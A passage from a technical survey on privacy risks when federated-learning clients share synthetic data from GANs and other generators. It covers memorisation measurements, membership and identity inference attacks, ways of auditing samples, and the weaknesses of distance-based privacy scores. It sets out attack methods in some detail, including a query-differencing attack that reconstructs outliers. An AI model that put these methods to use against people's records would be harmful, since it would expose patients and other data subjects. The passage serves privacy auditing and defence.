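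It is less clear whether revealing the class mix counts as a privacy leak. Clients exchange samples because they lack one another's classes, so each has to reveal which classes it holds. The exchange does not require them to reveal the class proportions, which a company may regard as a trade secret. A client with a class-conditional generator can hide the proportions by sending the same number of samples for each class. SDA-FL's clients cannot do this because they upload unlabelled samples. When a class is very small, the class mix also reveals information about individuals. If the clinic has one patient with a rare tumour, any sample of that tumour reveals that such a patient exists and probably what the tumour looks like.

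### How copies add up

Suppose that a client has 500 records and that 1% of its generator's samples are near-copies of a training record picked at random. Any one sample then has a chance of $0.01/500$, or 1 in 50,000, of copying a particular record. If the client shares $M$ samples, the chance that at least one of them copies that record is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{q}{n}\right)^{M}$$

| Copying rate | Samples shared | Near-copies expected | Chance of exposure per record | Records exposed |
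|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,500 (one round) | 25 | 4.9% | about 24 |
| 1% | 25,000 (ten rounds) | 250 | 39% | about 197 |
| 10% | 2,500 (one round) | 250 | 39% | about 197 |

If a client shares 2,500 samples per round and 1% are near-copies of training records, ten rounds produce 250 near-copies. This exposes as many records as a single round in which 10% of the samples are near-copies. Fewer than 250 records are exposed in each case because some are copied more than once. A client that shares samples every round should therefore assess the privacy risk of all the samples it will send, not just one batch.

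The table applies to an observer who sees every sample, such as the server in PerFED-GAN. A client that receives only 25 of the samples in a round still has a 22% chance of getting at least one near-copy.

Assuming that copies fall evenly over the records understates the danger to the patients most at risk. If the same 25 near-copies all came from 50 unusual records, each of those 50 would have a 39% chance of exposure in a single round, and the other 450 would have none. The average over all 500 patients would be about 4%, which would hide the higher risk to those 50.

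Measurements show that diffusion models copy some training images more often than others. Majhi and Bagchi trained one on 500 CIFAR-10 images and drew 500 samples. They counted a sample as a copy if its distance to a training image was less than a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images. By this rule, 103 samples were copies, and they reproduced 74 different images. If every training image had been equally likely to be copied, the expected number would have been about 93.

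Their results for GANs were very different. They trained six GANs on between 50 and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and none of the 3,000 samples was a copy. If all six copied at the same rate, that rate was probably below 0.1%, or at most two or three near-copies in 2,500 samples. The 1% in the table is therefore a cautious assumption for a small GAN. However, the generators had only 1.2 million parameters, and the rule compares pixels, so it would miss a mirrored copy.

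The samples still contained traces of the training data. Samples from the GAN trained on 50 images were closer to a training image than to an unseen one 83.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for a generator without memorisation. The same measure found no statistically significant preference for training images in the GANs trained on 100 images or more. Another measure of closeness found one with 200 images, but only in one of two training runs. A client that checked its samples only for copies would have passed all of these generators, including the one trained on 50 images.

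The difference matters when a newer type of generator replaces the GANs in an exchange. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) cites work in which medical diffusion models leaked 59% of a small set of angiography images and 33% of a larger set of knee scans.

### New images of real people

Webster and colleagues' experiment remains the clearest demonstration that a GAN can leak identities. The attacker suspects that some of 8,631 people appear in the training data, and has other photographs of all of them. The attacker trains a classifier to recognise all 8,631, draws about 17,000 faces from the generator, and flags the people who are the classifier's most frequent predictions. Webster and colleagues reported what share of the flagged people were in the training data, and what share of the people in the training data the attack found. The counts below are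 calculated from those rates, for StyleGAN at the stricter of two thresholds.

| People in the training data | Training images | People flagged | Correctly flagged | Share of training people found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10,000 | 69 | 17 | 57% |
| 58 | 20,000 | 74 | 30 | 52% |
| 111 | 40,000 | 59 | 41 | 37% |
| 220 | 80,000 | 49 | 37 | 17% |
| 440 | 160,000 | 28 | 12 | 3% |
| 880 | 320,000 | 21 | 3 | 0.3% |

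With 111 people in the training data, 69% of the attacker's accusations were right, against 1.3% for random guesses. With 880 people, the attack did little better than guessing. Even the smallest dataset had 10,000 images, so having many images does not protect a client if the images show only a few people. However, the number of images grew with the number of people, so the experiment cannot completely separate the two effects.

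Adding other people to the data did not protect those with many photographs. In a second experiment, the training data contained 2,000 people with 20 photographs each and 80 people with 300 each. The attack flagged 32 people as members of the smaller group and was right about 18. A hospital with thousands of patients could expose its few long-term patients in the same way.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) later found such leaks in published datasets. In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, they compared six synthetic face datasets with the real photographs used to train the generators. They inspected the most similar pairs by eye and found leaked faces in all six datasets, including SFace and IDNet, which were generated by GANs. They had to check by eye because the face recognition software matched almost every synthetic face to some real one, and people rejected some of those matches.

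Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, showed that raw similarity can wrongly suggest leakage. By the usual test, nearly every image in nine synthetic datasets matched someone in two large collections of real faces, even where the generator had never seen the collection. They proposed a score that compares how close synthetic people are to real people with how close real people are to one another. A score of 50 means the two are equally close, and a higher score indicates a leak. Against their own training data, IDNet scored 57.1 and SFace2, a successor of SFace, scored 68.5. When the comparison used single images instead of the average of each synthetic person's images, the scores fell to 26.1 and 29.7. Both datasets therefore contained some people who were too close to real ones, although the images themselves were new.

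Both generators had trained on about 494,000 photographs, with each real person as a class label. Two other GAN-made datasets, whose generators did not use real people as labels, scored 33.3 and 22.0, although their training data also differed. Using people as labels is particularly dangerous in federated learning. If each phone in a group holds its owner's face as its only class, a good sample of that class is a new picture of the owner, so the phones cannot share good samples without leaking identities.

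GANs trained on fingerprints also leak information about their training data. In *Fingerprint Membership and Identity Inference Against Generative Adversarial Networks*, Cavasin, Mari and colleagues (2024) trained four GANs on between 1,200 and 9,600 prints, using three scans of each finger. Their attacker ranked a pool of prints, half of them from people in the training data, by how likely each was to be a member. Random guessing would put about 10 members in the top 20.

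| Training prints | True members in the top 20 | Other scans of training fingers in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 13 | 12 |
| 2,400 | 12 | 13 |
| 4,800 | 19 | 18 |
| 9,600 | 14 | 12 |

The last column comes from a separate test in which the attacker had only scans that were not used to train the GAN. The attack worked almost as well, so keeping the original scans secret would not have protected their owners. The widely cited 19 out of 20 is the best of four results, and 12 to 14 hits out of 20 are hard to distinguish from chance. Chance has less effect on the results for the top 200. Of these, 108 to 144 were true members, compared with the 100 expected from guessing.

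### How much the size of the training set matters

Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *When do GANs replicate?*, trained two large GANs, BigGAN and StyleGAN2, on faces, flowers and bedrooms. The share of replicated images fell exponentially as the dataset grew or became more complex, so the first few thousand records a client adds reduce replication far more than later ones. The rate of decay was similar across GANs and datasets, so they used it to estimate how many images a GAN needs to avoid replication. They may have seen replication where Majhi and Bagchi later saw none because their networks were much larger.

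Membership also becomes easier to infer when a GAN trains on fewer records. *Generating synthetic mixed-type longitudinal electronic health records for artificial intelligent applications* (Li, Cairns and colleagues, 2023) introduces EHR-M-GAN, which generates a day of vital signs and treatments for an intensive-care patient. The researchers trained it on different shares of a cohort of 28,344 patients. Their attacker had the records of all candidates and used the synthetic patients to infer which records had been in the training data. When the GAN had trained on 90% of the data, the attacker was right 52.7% of the time, close to chance, and found 53.3% of the members. With 20% of the data, accuracy rose to 62.4% and the share of members found rose to 73.2%. Even 20% of this cohort is thousands of patients, more than many clients in a federation have. An attacker may also still identify a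 few patients with confidence when average accuracy is near 50%.

Smaller training sets do not always leak more. The fingerprint attack worked best on the second-largest training set, and in *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020), GANs trained on fewer records produced samples that lay farther from those records. A possible explanation in the paper is that the discriminator memorises a small training set and rejects the generator's samples so easily that the generator learns little from it. A client with few records may then end up with poor samples that reveal little and a discriminator that has memorised its data. This is dangerous in PerFED-GAN, where clients may publish their discriminators.

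## Testing samples for leakage before they are shared

A client can find out how much its samples reveal by attacking them before sending them. The usual attack is membership inference, which can also detect more serious leaks, because anyone who recognises a patient in a synthetic image learns that the patient's data was used to train the generator.

### Membership inference as a game

Researchers define membership inference as a game between a challenger, who holds the records, and an attacker:

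1. The challenger trains a generator on some of the records and draws samples from it.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads, they pick a record at random from the training data (a member). On tails, they pick a record from the same population that the generator never saw (a non-member).
3. The attacker receives the record and the samples, but not the result of the toss.
4. The attacker guesses whether the record is a member.

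Most attacks give the record $x$ a score $f(x)$ and guess "member" if the score is above a threshold. According to *GAN-Leaks*, the ideal score is the probability that $x$ was in the training data, given everything the attacker has seen. Nobody can calculate that probability for a GAN, so each attack uses a substitute, such as a score based on the distance from $x$ to the nearest sample.

A client that audits its own samples runs the attack itself, scoring many records that were in the GAN's training data (members) and many that were not (non-members). The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Lowering the score threshold for flagging a record raises both rates. Many papers summarise the results across all thresholds with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random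 member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a client tests an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The attack flags 28 members and 2 non-members. It is right about those 28 members and about the 998 non-members it left alone, so its accuracy is

$$\frac{28 + 998}{2000} = 51.3\%$$

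The attack was right about 28 of the 30 records it flagged, or 93%. Someone who flagged 30 records at random would do that well less than once in two million tries. A client that looked only at the attack's overall accuracy might miss this and conclude that its samples are safe, because tossing a coin for each record would do at least as well about one time in eight. The attack reveals nothing about most records but is highly reliable on a few.

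The AUC can hide the same problem, because it also averages over all records. A better measure is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. In this example, the true-positive rate is 2.8% at a false-positive rate of 0.2%. *Synthetic data as an enabler for machine learning applications in medicine* (Rajotte, Bergen and colleagues, 2022) recommends this measure for medical data, citing the argument that an attack has succeeded if it reliably exposes even a few people. The paper's test of a generator of synthetic PET scans reports the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 2% alongside the average accuracy.

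The 93% precision depends on the test having as many members as non-members. Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, note that equal numbers may favour the attacker. Suppose an insurer runs the same attack on 100,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 are in the clinic's data. It flags 28 members and about 198 non-members, so only 12% of the people flagged are members. That is still a leak, since an applicant picked at random has a 1% chance of being in the data. The true and false positive rates are the same in both situations, so an audit should report them so that readers can work out the precision for the attacker they are worried about.

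Small clients have trouble measuring low false-positive rates. With 100 non-members, wrongly flagging one as a member makes the rate 1%. Even with 1,000, the 0.2% above comes from two records, and a third would have raised it to 0.3%.

### The audit, step by step

Before any training, the client randomly sets aside some of its records as non-members, which the generator never sees. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025), a review from the synthetic-data company Gretel, describes setting aside 5% of the data. For a client with 500 records that is 25 non-members, too few to measure any false-positive rate below 4%. Setting aside 100 would be better, although the generator then trains on only 400 records and may leak more. The client can also run the audit five times, setting aside a different 100 records each time, so that every record is tested once as a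 non-member. This involves training five generators, so the result describes the training method and not one particular set of samples.

The client should split the data by person. If a patient has ten scans and the generator trains on nine of them, the tenth is a poor non-member because the generated samples may well resemble it. The audit should score people as well as single records. *Finding Connections* (Ward, Wang and Cheng, 2026) studies synthetic databases in which one customer has many transactions. It includes a constructed example where the number of transactions reveals which customers are members. Attacks on single rows did no better than guessing, while an attack on each customer's complete set of rows reached an AUC of 0.999.

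The client trains the generator with the same network, settings and number of training steps as in the real exchange. In PerFED-GAN, the client's classifier is also the discriminator, so it must not train on the records set aside as non-members either. If the client later retrains on all its records, it will share samples from a generator it has not audited. It is safest to share samples from the audited generator, even though that generator never trained on the non-members.

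An audit should draw as many samples as the client will share over all rounds. Hilprecht and colleagues found that one version of their attack was still improving at a million samples. An audit with a million samples would therefore overstate the risk of sharing 2,500, and an audit with 2,500 would understate the risk of sharing that many in each of 100 rounds.

The client should run several attacks, because an attack that works on one generator may fail on another. It should also check its most unusual records separately, since the risk is usually highest for them.

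The client should report the true-positive rate of every attack at a fixed low false-positive rate, the numbers of members, non-members and samples, and what each attack assumed the attacker knew. If the client tries several attacks and reports only the average, weak attacks can hide the success of a strong one. Steier and colleagues describe a scheme with this weakness, which computes a grade by averaging over all simulated attacks.

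### Scores from nearby samples

The attack in *GAN-Leaks* for someone who has only the samples $g_1, \dots, g_M$ uses the distance to the nearest one:

$$L(x) = \min_i \, d(x, g_i)$$

A small distance suggests that the record was in the training data. For images, $d$ combines the pixel difference with LPIPS. This score can mislead because some images are easy for any generator to imitate. A photograph of a plain round mole will be close to some sample whether or not the patient was in the training data, while one of an odd-shaped mole may be far from every sample even if the patient was.

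*GAN-Leaks* corrects for this by calibration. The attacker trains a second GAN, the reference, on similar data that does not include the victim's records, and subtracts the distance to its nearest sample:

$$L_{\text{cal}}(x) = L(x) - L_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

Suppose the plain mole is 0.20 from the clinic's nearest sample and 0.21 from the reference GAN's, while the odd mole is 0.50 from the clinic's and 0.70 from the reference's. By raw distance, the plain mole looks more like the member. Subtracting the reference distances gives −0.01 for the plain mole and −0.20 for the odd one, so the odd mole now looks more like the member. The reference GAN's training data need not closely match the target's. To attack GANs trained on one collection of faces, the researchers trained the reference on another, and calibration improved the attack on every GAN they tried.

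Even without calibration, the nearest-sample attack reached an AUC above 0.95 against two GANs trained on up to 512 faces, using only about as many generated samples as there were training images. The attack weakened as the training set grew. Many clients in a federation hold about 500 images, and in PerFED-GAN a client sends more samples than that in its first round.

Hilprecht and colleagues count the samples near the record instead of measuring the distance to the closest one:

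$$f(x) = \frac{1}{M}\,\#\{\, i : d(g_i, x) \le r \,\}$$

The result depends on the radius $r$. If it is too large, the count mostly reflects how common images like the record are, and if it is too small, nearly every record scores zero. The best rule in their tests set $r$ to the median distance from a candidate record to its nearest sample, so that half the candidates have at least one sample in range. The result also depends on how distance is measured. On handwritten digits, comparing images by their 40 main components, the directions in which digit images vary most, worked better than comparing them by the orientation of their edges.

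In one experiment, an attacker was given two sets of 100 images of digits, one from the 6,000 used to train a GAN and one from outside the training data. The attacker picked the right set about 75% of the time. Against a variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model, the figure was nearly 100%, although the attack was right only about 60% of the time when it had to judge each image separately. Weak evidence about single images adds up when the attacker knows that they belong together, as with thirty scans from one patient. The attack is also cheap. With a million samples, it took about seven minutes on a machine that cost $0.90 an hour.

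### A discriminator trained on the shared samples

The discriminator of a GAN tends to give its training records higher scores than other real records. *LOGAN*, as described in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (2025), uses this when the attacker has the discriminator. The attacker ranks the candidates by the discriminator's output and takes the top $n$, where $n$ is the size of the training set. This attack found every training record in *LOGAN*'s experiments. A PerFED-GAN client should run this attack before publishing its classifier.

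Someone who has only the samples can build a substitute discriminator by training a new GAN with the shared samples as its "real" data. The new discriminator learns to tell the shared samples from the new generator's imitations, so it gives high scores to images with the peculiarities of the shared samples. If the client's generator has overfitted, the client's training records also have those peculiarities. The score is the new discriminator's output, $f(x) = D'(x)$.

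*HT-Fed-GAN* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses this attack to test a GAN that several holders of tabular data trained together, because recipients of published data see only the data. The attack needs no reference data, but it relies on a second GAN, which may train badly. *LOGAN* reports that attacks without the original discriminator recovered up to 80% of the training set, though some of them used extra knowledge about the data. In Hilprecht and colleagues' tests on digits, neither this attack nor the one that uses the original discriminator did significantly better than guessing.

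### The ratio of two densities

Scores that look only at the synthetic samples cannot tell a memorised patient from a common kind of patient, since both have many samples nearby. van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, therefore compare how common a record is among the samples with how common it is in the population. Their attack, DOMIAS, uses the score

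$$f(x) = \frac{p_G(x)}{p_R(x)}$$

where $p_G$ is the density of the samples around $x$ and $p_R$ is the density of real people. The attacker estimates $p_G$ from the shared samples and $p_R$ from a reference set of other people's records.

The ratio also does not depend on the scale used to express the data. Replacing incomes with their logarithms stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others, but this changes both densities at $x$ by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. An attacker using $p_G$ alone could reach opposite conclusions about the same person from incomes and from their logarithms.

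For the one-in-a-million patient in the earlier calculation, this ratio is about 21. But the attacker cannot detect it in a small set of samples. Only about one sample in 48,000 would resemble this patient, so 2,500 samples would usually contain none. Sharing more samples makes the ratio easier to estimate but does not change it.

DOMIAS detects members in sparsely populated regions of the data, where earlier scores detected few. Attacks that use only $p_G$ tend to classify people in these regions as non-members because few samples fall there. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that this makes people from minority groups look safe when they are the most exposed.

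The attacker needs reference data, and van Breugel and colleagues argue that a cautious publisher should assume the attacker has it, because the publisher cannot control who else collects similar records. This is plausible in federated learning because the other clients are hospitals or companies with records of the same kind. A client that lacks a class would have to find reference data for it elsewhere. Density is also hard to estimate for images, which have thousands of pixels. When Hilprecht and colleagues used a standard density estimate as the score on images, it did no better than guessing. An auditor would probably have to reduce each image to a few features before computing the ratio.

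### Shadow models

The attacks above look for samples near a record, but a record can also influence the samples in other ways, for instance by shifting an average. Shadow models can pick up any such influence. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso brought the method from classifiers to synthetic data. It goes like this for one target record:

1. The attacker collects auxiliary records from the same population and draws many training sets from them, each as large as the victim's.
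2. They put the target into half of these sets.
3. They train a generator on each set, by the same method as the victim, and draw a synthetic dataset from each generator.
4. They summarise each synthetic dataset with a list of numbers, such as the mean, variance and extremes of each column.
5. They train a classifier to tell from these numbers whether the target was in the training set.
6. They apply the classifier to the samples the victim shared.

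The score is the classifier's estimated probability that the target was a member. Later versions replace the summary in step 4 with answers to counting queries, such as how many synthetic people share the target's age, job and marital status.

The attacker has to know how the victim trained the generator. Rajotte and colleagues point out that even publishing the untrained code makes synthetic data more vulnerable for this reason. In many federated protocols all clients train the same kind of GAN, so every client knows the method. PerFED-GAN is a partial exception because each client keeps its discriminator's design secret.

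Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, ran several attacks on the record of one unusual person in a table of US census records. The figures are AUCs for three GANs that generate tables.

| Generator | Shadow models with summary statistics | Shadow models with counting queries | DOMIAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPGAN, without its privacy noise | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
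| PATE-GAN | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| CTGAN | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

On CTGAN, DOMIAS alone detected almost no leakage, whereas shadow models with counting queries reached an AUC of 0.80. The shadow-model approach required training 500 generators for each GAN, and some of the attacks took about five days. Because all of this tests only one record, auditors cannot run it on every patient and usually choose a few outliers.

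### Two recent methods

*ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) reduces the number of generators to two by changing the test. The auditor splits the data into two groups of target records, $T_1$ and $T_2$, and an optional shared remainder $R$. One generator trains on $T_1$ and $R$, the other on $T_2$ and $R$, and each produces a synthetic dataset. The auditor trains a classifier to tell the two synthetic datasets apart until it does so almost perfectly on its training data, then applies it to the real target records. If the classifier can tell which group a record came from, the samples carry traces of their own training records. If the samples reflected only the population, the classifier's AUC would be about 0.5.

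Scassola and colleagues compared the method with others on three tables and eleven generators, each trained on 1,000 records. They counted a leak as detected if the AUC was above 0.5 in every repetition. With four repetitions, a generator that leaks nothing would meet this condition by chance about one time in sixteen.

| Test | Generators trained | Extra records, as a multiple of the training set | Leaks found |
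|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to closest record | 1 | 1 | 3 of 33 cases |
| DOMIAS | 1 | 6 | 22 of 33 |
| ReMIA | 2 | 1 | 24 of 33 |
| Shadow models, typical record | 1,200 | 20 to 74 | 9 of 21 |
| Shadow models, most unusual record | 1,200 | 20 to 74 | 19 of 21 |

ReMIA is the most practical of these for a client with few records, because it needs no outside data. Its scores had a strong rank correlation with those of DOMIAS (0.91), but almost none with those of the shadow-model attack on the most unusual record (0.17). The generator that ReMIA ranks as safest for the average patient could therefore still leak the most about the most unusual one. The client must also train each generator on only half its data, or on two thirds if the two training sets share records. ReMIA tests the training method, not the samples the client is about to send, and Scassola and colleagues tried it only on tabular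 data. They work for Aindo, a company that sells a synthetic data generator.

The clustering attack that Mustaquim published in December 2025 doesn't need a target record. The attacker runs a clustering algorithm on the samples and takes the most central sample of each dense cluster, called a medoid, as a guess at what some training records look like. An auditor who has the real data can measure how good the guesses are by choosing a distance $\tau$ and computing the share of medoids that have a real record within $\tau$ and the share of real records that have a medoid within $\tau$.

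This test adds an attacker who knows nothing about any particular person, which the membership game leaves out, and it requires only drawing and clustering samples. But the evidence that it reveals membership is weak. Mustaquim trained the generators on the full datasets and kept no non-members, so it is unknown whether the medoids were closer to training records than to other people's. A good generator should produce many samples where many people have similar records, and medoids there will be close to real records without exposing anyone. The algorithm also discards isolated samples as noise, although an unusual patient might show up among them.

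The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The paper's summary gives the first figure as below 10% at $\tau = 0.1$ for PrivBayes, a generator designed for differential privacy. But the paper's list of distances for the census data shows nine in ten PrivBayes medoids within 0.052 of a real record, which would make the figure at least 90%. A client can use the attack to find samples worth inspecting by eye, but not to measure its risk.

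### Why distance scores do not show safety

Instead of running attacks, many companies check whether the samples are too close to the training data, most often with a score called distance to closest record (DCR). Ganev and De Cristofaro found that seven of twelve synthetic data vendors used it. The version they studied is meant to ensure that synthetic records are no closer to the training data than real records from people outside it. The client measures the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest training record, then does the same for real records held out from training. The samples pass if the 5th percentile of their distances is at least as large as that of the held-out records.

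The check can miss a small number of near-copies, which are the samples that leak the most. Suppose a client shares 2,500 samples and 25 of them are near-copies of patients' records. The 5th percentile is the 125th smallest distance. The 25 near-copies have the smallest distances, so they lower the 5th percentile only to about the 4th percentile of the other samples. If the other samples are a little further from the records than strangers' records would be, as blurry ones often are, the whole set passes. Even 124 exact copies would not bring the percentile to zero. A companion check for exact copies would also miss the near-copies, because each differs slightly from the original record.

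Ganev and De Cristofaro built a dataset that exposed all the most vulnerable people and still passed every test. They took every outlier in the training data, changed each by a tiny amount, and added a large number of identical points from the middle of the distribution, which dominated the percentiles. A GAN with mode collapse that also memorises a few rare records could produce something similar by accident. The two researchers also point to a mistake in the reasoning behind such checks. A generator that does as well on new records as on its training records generalises on average, but it can still memorise a few people, and privacy depends on the worst-off person.

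*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) observes that users of such similarity scores rarely explain why closeness should measure privacy. In the table above, DCR missed most of the leaks that ReMIA and DOMIAS found. A close match is still a reason to inspect a sample. The nearest-sample attack uses the same distances, but it scores every candidate record and compares members with non-members, so a few exposed people show up in the true-positive rate.

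The scores can also leak information about the training data. Ganev and De Cristofaro considered a service that lets users submit any synthetic dataset and returns the share of exact copies. An attacker submits a dataset, then submits it again with the target's record added. If the share changes, the target was in the training data. This attack was right every time with just two queries. With more queries, they reconstructed between 78% and 100% of the outliers in the training data. The rule that samples reveal no more than their generator does not cover such a score, because it is computed from the real records. A client should keep detailed audit results to itself and should not run checks on datasets that others submit.

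### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that the samples leak, but failed attacks show only that those attacks did not work with the knowledge and number of samples they had. In a 2020 competition on synthetic data, no attack beat guessing on at least half of the datasets. van Breugel and colleagues cite that result, along with similar failures in earlier papers, as a source of false confidence, since DOMIAS later did better by adding a reference set. The CTGAN figures above show the same gap between attacks on a single generator.

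An attacker may also have information that the auditor did not consider, such as other photographs of the patients. Clients cannot recall samples once they have sent them, so an attacker can try methods invented years later. Only a formal guarantee covers future attacks. Under differential privacy, for example, ε and δ limit how well any attack can do. Failing an audit is therefore a good reason to reject a set of samples, but passing one is weak evidence that the samples are safe.

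### An audit of synthetic brain scans

*Mining multi-center heterogeneous medical data with distributed synthetic learning* (Chang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports one of these audits, on images meant for several medical centres. The design resembles MD-GAN, except that the generator turns an outline of a skull and tumour into a synthetic MRI image. The researchers tested it on BraTS, a public collection of brain tumour scans, divided among three centres.

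In the main test, the attacker had the synthetic images, which the researchers had rotated, scaled or shifted at random. The attacker also had 600 real images from one centre and knew which 300 were in the training data. A curious participating hospital would know about as much. For each real image, the attacker found the closest synthetic one and recorded two distances, one between pixels and one between features from an image classifier. The attacker then trained a simple classifier on the distances for the 600 images and used it to predict which of 2,000 images from the other two centres were in the training data. Half of them were.

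The attack found 52% of the members, 66% of its positive predictions were correct, and its AUC was 0.65. These figures imply that it flagged about 520 members and 268 non-members, for an accuracy of 63% and a false-positive rate of 27%. In another test, where the attacker could query the generator, Chang and colleagues gave the generator the outline from a real image and compared the result with that image. The AUC was only 0.55. They concluded that the risk of membership inference was low.

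The results do not support so firm a conclusion. An AUC of 0.65 is clearly above chance. The researchers reported no true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, so a few patients could have been identifiable with near certainty. The 1,000 non-members were also less varied than their number suggests, because they were drawn from the held-out images of only 36 patients at those two centres, with 60 to 70 images each, and images of one brain resemble one another. The attack judged each image separately, but an attacker with a patient's whole scan could combine the evidence from all of its images.

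Chang and colleagues did not try shadow models, arguing that an attacker without access to the discriminators could hardly train good ones and that GANs are difficult to train. The argument is reasonable for an outside attacker, but each participating centre runs its own discriminators.

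## Whether more faithful samples leak more

The usual argument that fidelity and privacy conflict is that samples help a receiver only if they carry information from the client's private records, that more faithful samples carry more of this information, and that anyone who holds the samples can use it to learn about the people in the records.

If every step held in all cases, a client could gain privacy only by giving up accuracy. The inference to the last step is the weak point, because the first two steps concern what the records reveal about patients in general, while the last concerns what they reveal about one patient.

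### From a population to a person

Let $\theta$ stand for the facts about the population that a clinic's patients come from, such as how wide malignant moles tend to be. Let $X$ be the clinic's records and $S$ the samples it shares. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the clinic made the samples from its own records alone, what they reveal about those records splits exactly into two parts:

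$$I(S;X) = I(S;\theta) + I(S;X \mid \theta)$$

The first part is what the samples reveal about the population, which is what the receivers want. The second part, the leakage, is what the samples would still reveal about the records to someone who already knew the population perfectly. Useful samples need a large first part, but the formula doesn't imply that the second part grows with it.

In practice the two are connected, because the clinic has to estimate the population from a limited number of patients. Suppose its generator learns only averages. It describes each mole by $d$ independent features and reproduces the average of each feature over the clinic's $n$ patients. An insurer knows the true population averages and the features of one applicant. For each feature, the insurer multiplies the applicant's deviation from the population average by the samples' deviation from it, then adds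 up the products. If the applicant is in the data, their record has pulled every average slightly towards itself, so the sum tends to be positive. Otherwise it is zero on average. With normally distributed features and an unlimited supply of samples, the AUC of this attack for a typical applicant is about

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution.

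| Averages reproduced | 500 records | 5,000 records | 50,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 2,000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The average of one feature over 500 patients reveals almost nothing. The averages of 2,000 features over the same patients give the attack an AUC of 0.92, even though each average describes the whole group and no sample copies anyone. The attack would be weaker on real images because their features are correlated, so a network that outputs 2,000 features provides fewer than 2,000 independent ones.

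Making a generator more faithful can raise or lower leakage. Leakage rises if the generator reproduces more features of the same 500 patients, but falls if it learns from 50,000 patients instead, which also makes each average ten times as accurate.

Some applicants are twice as far from the average in every feature as a typical applicant. They are as exposed as the typical applicant would be with four times as many features. With 5,000 records and 2,000 features, the AUC is 0.81 for them and 0.67 for the typical applicant.

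### Realism, diversity and copying

Fidelity combines three properties that affect privacy differently. Realism means each sample looks like a real record. Diversity means the samples cover the variety of real records. Copying means the samples match the training records more closely than they match other records from the same population.

Samples can be realistic without containing much information about individuals. For example, a generator that produces only one ordinary mole, but renders it perfectly, reveals hardly anything about any patient.

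Diversity is harder to achieve without leakage, because a generator can learn the rare kinds of record only from the few people who have them. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, mention a theory that classifiers must memorise some examples to generalise well, and suggest it may extend to generative models. The calculation with averages also implies more leakage for rare kinds of record, because $n$ is the number of records in a class if the generator learns separate averages for each class. For a class with a dozen images, as in PerFED-GAN's non-IID experiment, reproducing just 100 independent features would give an AUC of about 0.98.

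The standard fidelity score, FID, rewards a generator for copying its training records, even though the copies give receivers nothing they need beyond what the real records would. Three hypothetical generators for a clinic with 500 patients illustrate this. The blurred generator gets the average of every feature right, but its standard deviation is 0.7 where the population's is 1. The faithful generator draws new patients from the population. Neither has learned anything from the 500 records. The copying generator returns the clinic's records at random. The scores below are average FIDs over 100 independent features, ignoring correlations.

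| Generator | FID against the 500 training records | FID against 500 other patients | Value to a receiver | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 9.3 | 9.3 | Low, because rare kinds of mole are missing | 0.5 |
| Faithful | 0.3 | 0.3 | Highest, like an endless supply of new patients | 0.5 |
| Copying | 0 | 0.6 | The same as the 500 real records | 1.0 |

The copying generator scores better than the faithful one when measured against the training records, but twice as badly when measured against other patients. The accuracy of the receivers' classifiers would not reveal the copying either, since 500 real records are very useful to a client that has none of that class.

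No client can build the faithful generator from 500 records. A real generator falls between the faithful one and the copying one, and its FID against the training set can keep improving until it copies the training records.

### Scores that do not reward copying

The simplest correction is to compute FID against records that the generator has not seen. *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, a 2025 work on deep learning theory, trained diffusion models on part of CIFAR-10 and computed FID against all 60,000 images. One model had trained on 16,384 images, so nearly three quarters of the comparison images were new to it. Its FID fell until it began to reproduce training images, then gradually rose. Samples from just before that point were varied and of high quality, and the work found no copies among them.

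That result covers only copied records, but a generator can produce samples biased toward its training records without copying any, as Majhi and Bagchi's GAN trained on 50 images did. Small clients also have too few spare records to compute FID reliably.

Another correction adds a penalty for closeness to the training data. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) describes a public competition to generate images, with prize money and more than 11,000 submissions. Some participants lowered their FID by deliberately memorising the training images. Submissions also memorised by accident, which the organisers called a serious and possibly widespread problem. They had anticipated the cheating with a modified score, which *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) gives as

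$$\text{MiFID} = m_\tau \cdot \text{FID}$$

The factor $m_\tau$ penalises a set of samples whose distance to the training set falls below a threshold $\tau$. The score suits a competition, where the aim is to catch wholesale copying, but it is less suitable for checking privacy. The distance describes the whole set, so 25 near-copies among 2,500 samples would hardly change it.

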